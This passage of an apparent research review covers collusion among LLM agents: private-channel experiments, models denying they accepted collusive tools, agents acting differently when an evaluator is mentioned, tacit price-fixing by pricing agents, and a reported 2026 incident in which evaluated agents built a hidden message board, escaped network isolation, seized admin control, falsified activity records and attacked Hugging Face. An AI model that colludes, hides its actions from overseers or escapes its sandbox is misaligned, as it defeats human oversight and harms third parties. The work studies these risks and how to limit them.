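Nakamura and colleagues repeated the test 50 times with GPT-4.1 mini, and this time the pair's advantage rose by 2.18 points (interval 0.07 to 4.30). They chose this model because its advantage was high in the first test, so they treat the result as exploratory.

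When the researchers told the two agents to maximise their joint reward, the advantage rose in 15 of the 19 models. The collusion rating also rose by at least one point in 15 models, compared with two models without that instruction. This comparison changed both the channel and the instructions, so it doesn't show how much the instructed agents needed the channel.

Some instructed agents also failed to carry out their plans. To test whether this was because other agents had already claimed the best tickets, the researchers let a pair of colluding Kimi K2 agents choose first. The pair still gained no significant advantage and didn't take the better tickets that were available.

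The private channel gave the pair both secrecy and more opportunities to communicate, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the two. A second channel that everyone could read would have been a useful comparison.

Another experiment kept the private channel open but removed its secrecy. In 40 paired runs with GPT-5.4 mini agents instructed to collude, a monitoring model read the private messages and reported any joint planning to the whole team. The colluding pair's advantage fell from 3.80 points to 0.42.

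### Why fewer links can help a coalition

In the leakage experiments, fully connected groups tended to expose more secrets than chains, but Nakamura and colleagues found some evidence that fully connected teams collude less. These teams came closer to the best joint result than teams with fewer links, and a private channel was less likely to lead them to collude without being told to.

A separate test suggests a reason. The researchers told some agents to spread false claims during a meeting-scheduling task, for example that a colleague was away all week. In most topologies, belief in a claim grew roughly in proportion to the number of liars when they all made the same claim about the same colleague. When each liar picked a different colleague, belief often stayed low in fully connected and star-shaped groups. Agents in those groups are at most two steps apart, so honest agents could check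 a claim with others nearby.

Cutting links can therefore slow a leak, but it can also make it harder for honest agents to correct a lie. Agents did better with a trustworthy source than when they relied on their colleagues. When every agent could see a fixed record of the colleague's real availability, acceptance of the false claim fell from 8 of 40 cases to none.

What the colluders could do also mattered. In a simulated hospital, the researchers told coalitions to favour themselves without reducing the overall result. Average regret, on a normalised scale, was 0.02 to 0.08 for coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies, and 0.20 to 0.32 for coalitions of departments only, without that agent's support. Limiting what a powerful agent can do alone may therefore reduce the gains from collusion even if every channel stays open.

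### Channels between competitors

Agents on a team with a shared goal have little reason to plot against the team unless told to, whereas competitors may profit at one another's expense. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) simulated a market in which both buyers and sellers name prices, and compared sellers that could message one another with sellers that could not.

Sellers colluded more when they could exchange messages, but those that colluded more tended to make less profit overall, so high prices didn't reliably benefit them. Regulatory oversight could reduce collusion, though sellers under urgent pressure sometimes kept coordinating prices anyway. The experiments covered only GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Pricing agents can also collude without messages, so cutting off chat between sellers would reduce the risk but not eliminate it.

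In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) added a private channel to two four-agent games. In Liar's Bar, a player lays cards face down and says what they are. The next player may challenge the claim, and whoever loses the challenge moves closer to elimination. In Cleanup, players collect apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans a river. Players can also freeze one another for a few turns.

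Partway through a series of games, the experimenters offered one agent a secret channel. If it accepted, it named a partner, and the channel opened only if the partner agreed. The experimenters didn't write the pair's messages, but the offer described the channel as secret and unfair to the other players. Four small models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, played the games.

In Liar's Bar, adding the channel lowered the colluders' challenge rate from 97.6% to 30.7% and raised their average score from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game. They shared their cards in about 80% of their messages and promised not to challenge each other in 74%. Scores also became less equal. On an index where 1 means that all players score the same, equality fell from 0.74 to 0.60 in Liar's Bar and from 0.94 to 0.67 in Cleanup.

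Other pairs received secret hints instead of a channel. The hints told partners in Liar's Bar not to challenge each other, even when they suspected a bluff, and to challenge the other players. These runs test whether agents follow instructions to collude. Scores were more equal than when agents could make their own plans through a private channel, with equality at 0.69 in Liar's Bar and 0.79 in Cleanup.

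### Whether agents turn down an unfair channel

If agents reliably refused channels that could help them collude, designers would have less need to block those channels. Zeng and Rudzicz offered the same channel and hints to twelve models. Ten accepted both at least 98% of the time, although they were told that these were unfair to the other players, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B refused every time.

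Both models were much more willing when the offer still described private, exclusive access but no longer called it unfair. The researchers later tested four newer models, with these results for a selection of models:

| Acceptance (%) | Channel, called unfair | Channel, neutral wording | Hints, called unfair | Hints, neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0 | 58 | 0 | 90 |
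| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 | 100 | 28 | 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 100 | 68 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Other changes in wording also affected acceptance. When the offer raised ethical concerns, acceptance among the larger models in the original group fell to between 0% and 16%, but three of the four small models still accepted more than half the time. When GPT-4.1 wasn't told to maximise survival and points, it accepted the hints only 14% of the time but still always accepted the channel.

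A model's refusal also doesn't prove that unfairness was the reason. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused even tools that were openly available to every player on equal terms, whereas Qwen2.5-72B always accepted them. Some models also behaved differently when told that an evaluator could inspect their decisions. Claude Opus 5 accepted the openly unfair channel only 20% of the time in that case, but every time when nobody mentioned an evaluator.

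Requiring a partner's consent blocked many alliances. GPT-4.1 always accepted the channel, but it often chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner, and Claude refused, so the channel opened in only 30% of cases. This protection depends on colluders choosing partners who refuse, and they might learn to choose others.

Asking agents afterwards whether they had accepted a collusive tool would also be unreliable. In 456 follow-up runs with the newer models, agents that had accepted one denied it 72 times, almost always when the observer could see only the agent's own report. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes also denied accepting fair tools, so a denial isn't always an attempt to hide collusion. An administrator would do better to block the channel outside the model and check the system's records.

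### Resuming the same collusion under different conditions

A channel that helps collusion start may not be needed to keep it going. To test what ends collusion, *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) changed the conditions for agents that were already colluding.

Two agents each check a Python function for bugs, exchange messages, and accept or reject each other's work. They may accept only on the basis of the partner's complete log, which is at least 2,000 characters long. But they have only two rounds of messages, limited to 200 characters each, so they can obey this rule only by rejecting everything. An agent earns 10 points if its verdict on the partner's work is correct and another 10 if the partner's verdict on its own work is correct. Accepting usually earns more points than rejecting. An episode counts as collusive if both agents accept.

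Cahyono didn't tell the agents to collude. Pairs that received no reward never colluded in ten episodes. Among the pairs he used for the main tests, the second joint acceptance came after an average of about six episodes with GPT-6-Luna, three with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and seven with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

This fits a broad definition of collusion, because the agents break their principal's rule and gain reward. But they may coordinate only slightly. An agent earns points for accepting correct work even if its partner rejects everything, so two agents could each decide separately to ignore the rule. Four of the 15 DeepSeek pairs and five of the 15 Gemini pairs made an explicit agreement, but none of the GPT-6-Luna pairs did.

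The experiment follows a "save-and-branch" design:

1. A pair works for reward until both agents have accepted each other's work in two episodes.
2. The experimenter saves the pair's complete history.
3. Several copies of the pair resume from that history, each with a different change.

All the copies have the same past, so a consistent difference between them is probably due to the change. Cahyono used 15 histories for each model, and usually continued them for five episodes. The pairs colluded in these percentages of the episodes that followed:

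| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| Reward stops, private reflections deleted | 66 | 100 | 90 |
| Reward stops, reasons for verdicts deleted | 26 | 99 | 100 |
| Reward stops, past messages deleted | 0 | 100 | 45 |
| Reward stops, all memory deleted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
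| Reward continues, all memory deleted | 12 | 79 | 16 |

### What deleting memory achieved

After the reward stopped, deleting both agents' whole memory ended collusion in every pair. Deleting only one part of the memory left some collusion in eight of the nine combinations of model and memory part, though it sometimes fell sharply. For example, deleting the reasons for GPT-6-Luna's verdicts reduced its collusion from 78% to 26%. In the ninth combination, deleting GPT-6-Luna's past messages ended collusion.

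The effect also depended on how collusion had begun. Gemini pairs that had made an explicit agreement still colluded in 96% of episodes after losing their past messages, compared with 22% for the other Gemini pairs, though only five pairs were involved. Cahyono suggests that the agents had restated the agreement elsewhere in their memory. An administrator who deleted only the chat could easily miss such copies.

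A full memory wipe was less effective while the reward continued. DeepSeek pairs with no memory of their earlier collusion still colluded in 79% of the next five episodes. They learned to collude again because the reward was still in place. Collusion returned more slowly in the other two models.

In a smaller test with five GPT-6-Luna histories, the agents' memory was limited to recent episodes after the reward stopped. Agents that remembered only the last two episodes stopped colluding at once. Those that remembered the last five colluded in 24% of the first five episodes and in none of the next five. Pairs with their full history colluded in 72% of episodes throughout. A short memory might therefore let collusion fade once its cause is gone, but Cahyono didn't test whether it would prevent collusion from forming while the reward continued. His agents also kept complete transcripts, and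 agents that store summaries could behave differently.

Wiping memory doesn't help if the same information is available elsewhere. In a pilot based on the double auction, Cahyono wiped the memories and chat of five sellers that had all been asking the same price. The sellers then read the public record of trades and asked that price again. Trade prices had been clearly above the competitive price in only one of the five sessions, so the pilot provides little evidence about collusion, but it shows how a public record can replace a deleted memory.

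### What replacing a partner achieved

Cahyono also wiped the memory of just one agent, which in effect gave its partner a new colleague. After the reward stopped, the wiped agent never accepted unverified work, so joint acceptance ended. Its partner still accepted unverified work in 73% of verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. The wiped agent received its partner's messages but didn't start accepting unverified work.

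While the reward continued, collusion often soon returned after one agent was replaced. Within five episodes, pairs with one experienced colluder had colluded at least twice in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs and 13 of 15 Gemini runs, compared with 2 of 15 and 4 of 15 for pairs of fresh agents. All the DeepSeek pairs started colluding within five episodes, with or without an experienced colluder. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer used a different model.

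The newcomers seem to have learned mainly from the reward. With GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek, newcomers paired with an experienced colluder were not clearly more willing to accept unverified work than those paired with another newcomer. Pairs with an experienced colluder could collude sooner because one agent was already willing.

### What opening and closing the channel achieved

Longer messages removed the original reason for breaking the rule. Cahyono told the agents that they could now send complete logs, and planted a fault in one agent's work. The other agent accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases with GPT-6-Luna, 0 of 45 with DeepSeek and 2 of 45 with Gemini. Agents with no memory of colluding accepted it about as rarely. More communication helped here, but the experiment can't show how much the colluders' judgement improved, because it didn't include colluders that received the same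 faulty work through the narrow channel.

In a smaller test that did close the channel, ten GPT-6-Luna pairs continued for three episodes without messages, although the reward was still available. The colluders accepted 4 of 60 pieces of work, compared with 50 of 60 in a test that started from the same histories but kept the channel open.

This is the most direct evidence here that cutting communication can end collusion, but it also stopped the agents from checking each other's work. Their instructions required concrete evidence before they accepted anything, and with no messages they had none. The test also didn't include reopening the channel to see whether the collusion returned.

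### Which limits prevented collusion and which ended it

The results from competitive settings suggest that withholding a channel can keep some collusion from starting, but they don't show that closing the channel later would have the same effect. The Liar's Bar players still had their private channel after promising not to challenge each other. If they had lost it, they might have remembered those promises and kept them. In the cooperative teams, the uninstructed agents' actions hardly changed when they gained a private channel, so there was little collusion for a limit to prevent.

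Agents denied a private channel still have the public one. *Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues, 2026) found that some models, when told to look for a fellow schemer, could find willing partners through ordinary public conversation.

Deleting all memory ended collusion that had already formed, but it did so reliably only without the reward. Closing the channel also ended collusion, but it made the agents' normal work impossible. Deleting part of the memory or replacing one partner did not end collusion reliably. The tests of whether agents accept an unfair channel don't show that collusion can be prevented or ended, because they measure what agents do when they are offered the channel.

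None of these experiments varied how many agents held a sensitive piece of information at the start. The colluding pairs in the code-checking task learned from their own rewards to ignore the rule, and the Liar's Bar players exchanged cards that each had received in the game. An administrator had no initial secret to keep from most of them. To test such a limit, researchers would need to vary how many agents in a larger group start with a useful secret, such as an answer key, while keeping the channels and rewards the same.

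## Collusion without messages

Tacit collusion is hard to prevent with access limits because it needs no messages. Even if a designer blocks every message between pricing agents, the agents can usually still see each other's prices.

### A two-seller example

Suppose sellers A and B offer similar products that cost each of them $1 to supply. Many customers choose the cheaper one, some stick with their favourite, and some buy neither if both are expensive. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, use a standard formula for demand of this kind. It implies these profits per period for every 1,000 potential customers:

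| | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | $1.47 | $1.47 | $222 | $222 |
| Both keep prices high | $1.92 | $1.92 | $337 | $337 |
| A undercuts B | $1.66 | $1.92 | $410 | $202 |

The competitive price is $1.47, because if both sellers charge it, neither can earn more by changing its price alone. The two sellers earn the most in total if both charge $1.92, the joint-profit price. But if B charges $1.92, A can earn more by cutting its price to $1.66 and taking some of B's customers.

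If the sellers competed only once, A would undercut B. When they compete every day, B can punish A for undercutting. Suppose each charges $1.92 if both charged $1.92 the day before, and $1.47 otherwise. A gains $73 by undercutting today, but from tomorrow it earns $222 a day instead of $337, a loss of $115 a day.

Whether that deters A depends on how much it cares about the future. Let δ be the value today of a dollar that A earns tomorrow. Keeping the high price is worth 337/(1 − δ) in total, and undercutting is worth 410 + 222δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the high price is at least as good if

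δ ≥ (410 − 337)/(410 − 222) ≈ 0.39.

The high price therefore holds if both sellers value a dollar earned tomorrow at 39 cents or more today. All each seller needs to know about the other is the price it charged yesterday.

The same reasoning can sustain any price between $1.47 and $1.92, and the sellers could also just compete. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) points out that the theory identifies which outcomes can last but not which one a particular learning process will reach, so researchers have to run the agents to find out.

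### From learning programs to language models

Calvano and colleagues published the best-known early experiment in 2020. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table estimating the long-run profit from each price it could charge in each situation. In their market, a situation was the pair of prices from the previous period. After each period, the program updates the estimate for the price it just charged, using the profit it earned and the highest estimate for the new situation.

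These programs learned to charge more than the competitive price. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer explain in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) that the programs also learned something close to the punishment rule, answering a price cut with cuts of their own that faded over several periods. But they learned very slowly. Keppo and colleagues trained similar programs until the programs' preferred prices had stayed the same for 100,000 periods in a row. Few firms could do that much trial and error with real customers.

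Language models don't need this training. Fish and colleagues had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods. Each agent saw both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods, along with its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next turn. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no suggestion of colluding and no mention that the competitor was a computer program. The agents could affect each other only through prices.

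The experimenters ran two versions of the instructions 21 times each, and both led to prices above the competitive level. One version told the agent to avoid anything that would undermine profitability, while the other mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. The first version led to higher prices than the second, with profits close to the maximum the two sellers could earn together. A 2026 revision of the paper reports that the results also hold with GPT-5.2.

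Fish and colleagues then tested whether the agents' notes about price wars affected their prices. They reset runs to an early period, replaced one agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the runs continue. That agent set substantially higher prices than it had with its original notes. The agents also tended to match a rival's price cuts and increases for several periods, as the punishment rule would require.

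Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret. Keppo and colleagues report that Assad and colleagues (2024) found that pricing algorithms at German petrol stations raised margins only where all local competitors had adopted them. This fits the example, in which one seller can't sustain a high price alone. But higher margins don't show that the algorithms were punishing price cuts. Petrol stations also display their prices at the roadside, so limiting messages between their pricing programs would hide little.

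### Which differences between sellers break collusion

Most of these experiments paired identical or very similar agents. Keppo and colleagues varied the agents' patience, data, type and number. They used a 32-billion-parameter version of the open model DeepSeek-R1. They told "patient" agents to value next period's profit at 95% of this period's and "impatient" agents to ignore future profit. Each market ran ten times for up to 1,000 periods.

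| Sellers | Average price | Above $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two impatient agents | $1.47 | 0% |
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | $1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient, only one sees its rival's past prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| Two patient, one running a smaller model | $1.78 | 21% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | $1.58 | 8% |
| Three patient agents | $2.00 | 36% |
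| Four patient agents | $1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient agents | $1.51 | 3% |

Prices were lower when the agents differed in patience, data or type of program, but only slightly lower when they differed in model size. The smaller model took longer to settle and then followed the larger one's lead.

The test of unequal data is the closest to an access limit. In a typical run, the agent that couldn't see its rival's prices settled at $1.60, and the other undercut it at $1.55. The model that Keppo and colleagues use predicts this. If B notices a price cut only with probability ρ, A needs more patience to resist undercutting. In the two-seller example, the condition becomes

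δ ≥ 73/(73 + 115ρ).

If B notices half of all cuts, the threshold rises from 0.39 to 0.56. If it notices one in ten, the threshold is 0.86.

The restriction worked less well with GPT-5-mini. In five runs of each market, prices fell only from 57% to 42% above the competitive level. Keppo and colleagues hid prices from only one of the two sellers, so their experiment doesn't show what would happen if neither could see the other's prices.

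The results for larger groups understate how high prices stayed, because Keppo and colleagues compare every price with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Their demand formula gives a competitive price of about $1.31 for five sellers. The five agents never settled on a stable price, but their $1.51 is about 15% above that level. The three agents charged $2.00, exactly the price that maximizes three sellers' joint profit.

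### Hiding the rival's price

Bichler and colleagues tested what agents need to see to keep prices high. In their most competitive market, the cheapest seller gets every customer. Agents that saw a full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price each period still kept their prices well above cost. Agents that worked from summaries of their own results and planned 25 or 50 periods at a time priced near the competitive level.

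To find out which difference mattered, the researchers changed one feature at a time in a market like the one Fish and colleagues used. Hiding the rival's price and replacing the full history with a summary lowered prices the most. They ran each variant only five times, and the results varied widely, so the size of each effect is uncertain.

The agents' notes changed as well. The agents discussed the rival in 96–99% of their notes when they had full histories and visible prices, but in only 3–6% when they had summaries and hidden prices.

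Even when prices are hidden, a seller can sometimes detect a rival's price cut from its own sales. In the two-seller example, B's sales fall from 367 to 220 when A undercuts it. In practice, demand also varies for other reasons, so B might mistake a slow week for a price cut and punish A, or overlook a real cut.

In one of Bichler and colleagues' runs, a language-model agent competed with a simple program that raised its price after making a sale and lowered it after failing to make one. The program did not use the agent's price, but the agent could see the program's. From the third period, the agent matched the program's price exactly, so both kept making sales and raising their prices. They reached the highest allowed price in period 21 and stayed there.

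High prices can last even when neither seller uses the other's price. Bichler and colleagues paired two copies of UCB, a standard algorithm that learns only from its own profits. After ten million periods, their prices were still 93% of the way from cost to the maximum. This is probably because identical copies tend to try the same prices at the same time, so neither learns how much it could earn by undercutting the other. Most other pairs of standard algorithms ended near the competitive price.

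### Groups that only watch one another

With more than two agents, a designer can also choose who sees whose actions. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) tested this with ten agents that played six games for 20 rounds each. The agents couldn't send messages, but they all received an anonymous summary of the last round. The experimenters also added as many as 90 one-way links, each letting one agent see another's past actions. With all 90 links, every agent could see the past actions of all the others.

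| Game | Group score with all 90 links, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Try an unknown option that may pay everyone more | 11% higher |
| Choose numbers that add up to a hidden target | 34% less error |
| Hunt together, which succeeds only if all ten join | no clear trend |
| Contribute to a shared pool | 41% lower |
| Contribute to a project that pays only above a threshold | 23% lower |
| Go to a bar that is enjoyable only when uncrowded | 35% lower |

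More information helped in the first two games, where an action that suited one agent usually suited the group, but hurt in the last three, where agents could gain at the group's expense. In the shared-pool game, each token an agent contributed returned half a token to that agent and five tokens to the group. Agents that saw others keeping their tokens tended to keep more of their own.

Keeping a high price resembles contributing to the pool, because each seller would gain by leaving it to the others. If the result carried over to pricing, letting sellers see one another's prices would weaken collusion, the opposite of what the two-seller experiments suggest. Group size may explain the difference. In a two-seller market, a seller can punish the one that undercut it, but an agent that stops contributing to a pool of ten punishes everyone. Consistent with this, Keppo and colleagues found that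 prices were lower and less stable with four or five sellers than with three. However, all of Ilami and Heydari's agents ran on one small, 7-billion-parameter model, which may simply have been prone to imitation.

Ilami and Heydari also compared four ways of arranging 40 links. Two clusters joined by a narrow bridge gave the worst results in all three games where individual and group interests conflicted, with scores 13–33% below those of the best arrangement. They suggest that bad habits took hold within each cluster because its members saw too little of the rest of the group. So dividing agents into compartments may keep a secret from spreading without improving how the agents behave.

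### Fines and written bans

An alternative to hiding agents' actions is to make collusion unprofitable. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a market based on the one in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), where language-model agents divided up products without exchanging messages. Two agents each decide how much of two products to sell, and each product's price falls as its total sales rise. The agents can collude by taking one product each.

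The researchers compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each across six pairings of models. The first had no rules against collusion. In the second, the agents' instructions banned collusion and market division. In the third, software looked for signs of market division and issued warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspensions. Firms could also earn credits that reduced their fines.

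Collusion counted as severe if the market was far more divided than under competition, for example if a firm's specialisation was more than two and a half times the competitive level. Severe collusion occurred in 45 of 90 runs without rules (50.0%), 40 of 90 with the written ban (44.4%) and 5 of 90 with enforced penalties (5.6%). The difference between having no rules and having the written ban is too small to show that the ban worked.

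The ban's effect also varied by model. On a severity scale from 0 to 4, it lowered the average for pairs of Grok-4 Fast agents from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised it for pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents from 2.93 to 3.60. Yet when Keppo and colleagues told patient GPT-5 Mini agents to avoid collusion, prices fell from 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it. The experiments differed in both the ban's wording and the market, so a ban's effect in one setting may not hold in another.

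This experiment tests penalties rather than access limits, because the agents could see the last 30 rounds of prices, quantities, profits and market shares in all three conditions. The penalties even depended on this visibility, since the software used the public market data to detect collusion. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues expect deterrence to work if

p·S ≥ Δπ,

where p is the probability that collusion leads to a penalty, S is the cost of that penalty, and Δπ is the extra profit per round from colluding. In the two-seller example the extra profit is $115, so if half of all collusion leads to a penalty, the penalty must cost at least $230.

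The 5.6% figure may overstate the benefit to customers. The software penalised the same kinds of concentration and specialisation that the researchers used to measure collusion, so agents could improve their score by avoiding those patterns while keeping prices high in some other way. Total profits fell by about 16%, but fines account for some of that drop. The threat of penalties didn't stop agents from trying to collude, and 81 of the 90 runs needed at least one warning, fine or suspension.

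### What hiding or delaying prices would cost

Blocking messages can still make collusion harder when prices stay visible. Sellers that can't talk have to find a shared price by trial and error, and they can't explain an accidental cut before a rival punishes it. In the double-auction experiments, sellers that could exchange messages colluded more. But in Keppo and colleagues' study, patient pairs needed only about 95 periods on average before their prices stayed close together, which would take about four days for software that reprices every hour.

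Delaying price data would prevent collusion only if the delay were long. Suppose sellers A and B each see the other's price only after k periods and can't infer it from their own sales. A can then undercut for k periods before B responds, and the high price holds if δᵏ is at least 0.39. With δ at 0.95, as for Keppo and colleagues' patient agents, it holds for delays of up to 18 periods. Sellers that reprice more often discount each period less, so they could keep the high price through a delay of more periods.

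Restricting access to current prices would hurt customers, who need them to find the cheapest seller. A platform could show prices to customers and hide them from sellers, but a seller's agent could visit the shop as a customer. A narrower option is to stop sellers from sharing data that customers never see. Keppo and colleagues note that the US Justice Department took this approach in its RealPage settlement, which targeted the use of competitors' nonpublic information in pricing algorithms. However, some of this data has other uses. For example, rental records show how much tenants are willing to pay as well as what competing landlords charge.

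Hiding prices could also slow competition between conventional pricing programs. In Bichler and colleagues' most competitive market, pairs of algorithms that used the rival's price reached the competitive level within 10,000 periods. Pairs that learned only from their own profits typically took about 600,000 periods, during which customers would pay more.

Agents on the same team also need to see one another's work. In Ilami and Heydari's discovery game, one agent's test of the unknown option could spare the others from trying it themselves, but only if they could see what that agent had done.

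## The message board built by OpenAI's agents, May to July 2026

In the spring and summer of 2026, OpenAI trained and tested large numbers of agents, each in its own isolated computing environment. Unlike pricing agents, which can watch one another's public prices, these agents were not supposed to see one another. But they could all install software from the same internal package store, and some found that they could leave messages there for others to read. In July, hundreds of agents used such messages to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

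The case is much larger than any of the experiments on leakage or collusion. It also includes an intervention, because OpenAI replaced the store and erased its contents partway through.

### What the investigators could see

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August 2026. On the same day, METR published an independent investigation by two of its staff and a scientist from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

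METR's team spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and answered seven agreed questions about the period from June 26 to July 13. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how the company responded. Most of what is known about those subjects, and about the events of May, therefore comes from OpenAI. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR says it noted in the report every removal that was important to the conclusions.

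The team had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, so AI agents did most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They made errors that the researchers took some time to notice, and METR can't rule out that the agents misled the team.

The team's transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity on the second visit, but the final set covered just over 90%. The team traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them. METR's counts of agents and messages are therefore probably more reliable than its account of the agents' reasons, which relies heavily on AI-written summaries.

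### From a stray file to a message board

On May 8, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it couldn't open because it had no internet access. While trying to get around this restriction, it wrote a file to the package store by accident. OpenAI's timeline also lists a file that agents wrote on April 20, but doesn't connect it with any attempt to communicate.

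An agent left the first deliberate message on May 12. It needed a protein database file that was missing, reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have it, and asked for an upload. From May 13, other agents exploring the store found notes like this and added their own.

The agents posted and read notes using shared credentials that OpenAI had given them for installing packages, so they didn't have to break into anything. As in the payroll example, a channel existed because some agents could write where others could read. METR adds that the software wasn't designed to keep its users' activity separate, so agents could notice one another's package installations even before any of them left a message.

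By May 26, agents had reached the internet through the store, partly by using information from the board. An OpenAI team noticed message-board activity around the same time. On June 27, a security alert led responders to an evaluation in which agents were using the store as an improvised message board, but on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. On July 4, heavy traffic from the agents made the store unavailable. The investigation that followed found that agents had also gained administrator control of it.

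OpenAI doesn't report how many agents used this early board, so its reach can't be compared with that of the board that replaced it.

### What happened after OpenAI replaced the store

On July 5 and 6, OpenAI took the store offline and set up a fresh copy, which erased the old messages. It removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the route agents had used to gain administrator control, and restricted the kinds of requests agents could make. It resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7.

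By the afternoon of July 8, agents were leaving one another messages in the new store, using a different feature of the software. That evening, an agent that hadn't seen those messages started another board, which became the main one. So agents came up with the idea at least twice within hours, without passing it on through the store.

OpenAI hadn't fully closed the channel, so what happened doesn't show that closing one achieves nothing. According to METR, agents could still post messages with the minimal permissions needed to install packages. OpenAI's measures were mainly meant to stop agents from taking over the store. The company says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet recognise that the board existed or that the agents' communication was significant.

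The episode shows that erasing messages and tightening some permissions can fail if agents still share a place where they can read and write. It doesn't show that agents would have got around complete separation. The incentive also remained, as it did after Cahyono's memory wipes, because OpenAI's agents still had tasks they couldn't solve alone.

OpenAI closed the channel more thoroughly after it discovered the attack. On July 20, it disabled 311 sections of the store that agents had used for messages, and it later removed the store from this research environment. But it also stopped the evaluation and, within days, shut down the main model involved. Because these changes came so close together, nobody can tell whether removing the store alone would have been enough.

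In July the agents also passed files through an outside service and Hugging Face datasets, although METR estimates that these channels carried only a small minority of the communication. The agents had to use the store to get past OpenAI's network controls and reach outside services, so cutting off their access to the store might have closed these channels too.

The material agents left in the store also remained after those agents had stopped running. On July 19, agents using a different internal model found material from the earlier attacks there and used it to regain administrator access.

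### How far the July board spread

The main board began with a single agent asking for ideas about a task it couldn't solve. METR counted the agents that posted in the next few hours:

| Time since first message | Agents that had posted | Messages, excluding files |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 53 | 1,188 |
| 6 hours | 76 | 1,953 |

By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had taken part, and they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

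Although only one agent knew about the board at the start, 53 were participating after three hours. Growth then slowed, with only 23 more agents joining in the next three hours. If participation had kept multiplying at its initial rate, as it could through a chain of personal contacts, it would have passed 2,800 by then. An agent had to look in the right part of the store to find the board, so growth probably depended on how many agents were exploring the store. Many more joined after OpenAI launched new sets of agents on July 10 and 11.

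The 1,200 participants were also a small share of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched for these evaluations. METR gives no exact total, but if there were at least 20,000, at most about 6% took part. An auditor using the marking procedure for access tables would have had to mark every agent that could read the store. This would have greatly overestimated the number of participants but correctly identified the channel.

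A low percentage was enough to cause serious harm because the group was so large. Six percent of 20,000 agents is 1,200, enough for one group to search for passwords while others build and test tools.

Posting an idea on the board also didn't guarantee that other agents would adopt it. On July 9, one agent announced a personal mailbox where others could leave replies, but none did. About five hours later, another agent apparently came up with the same idea independently, and this time other agents adopted it.

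Ease of use may also have mattered. At least three agents found ways to falsify small parts of their own activity records, but these didn't spread widely. Another agent then posted a version with ready-made code, and many others tried it. By July 13, about 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified records. METR suggests the ready-made code may be one reason this version spread more widely, but it isn't certain about the order of events.

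### Which agents joined the board

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must use a specific flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Some of these tasks appear to be impossible, because the flaw doesn't allow what the task requires. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model. The test's creators estimate that roughly 30–40% of the tasks are impossible.

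Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved. On average, an unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as a solved one.

Suppose that OpenAI launched 20,000 agents and divided them evenly among the tasks, and that 93% of the 1,200 participants had unsolved tasks. Then about 25% of the agents with unsolved tasks would have joined the board, compared with about 0.5% of the rest. The assumptions are only illustrative, but they show how information can spread much more widely within one group than the 6% average suggests. Agents with unsolvable tasks had the most use for help and were also the most likely to find it by searching the store.

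OpenAI also reports that agents were more likely to explore their surroundings and end up on the board at higher reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much text a model may produce while working on a problem. Agents that worked longer also had more time to find the board, so this doesn't necessarily mean that longer reasoning made them more willing to collude.

An administrator could therefore have reduced participation by removing broken tasks or giving agents less time, without changing which agents could contact which others. Removing broken tasks would also have improved the test, but shorter runs would have made it harder to measure the models' best performance, which was the purpose of the evaluation.

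### From shared passwords to a joint attack

On the morning of July 10, one agent found working credentials for Hugging Face accounts exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Agents did little in response for most of the next day, though some tried to create accounts or asked for access to private datasets.

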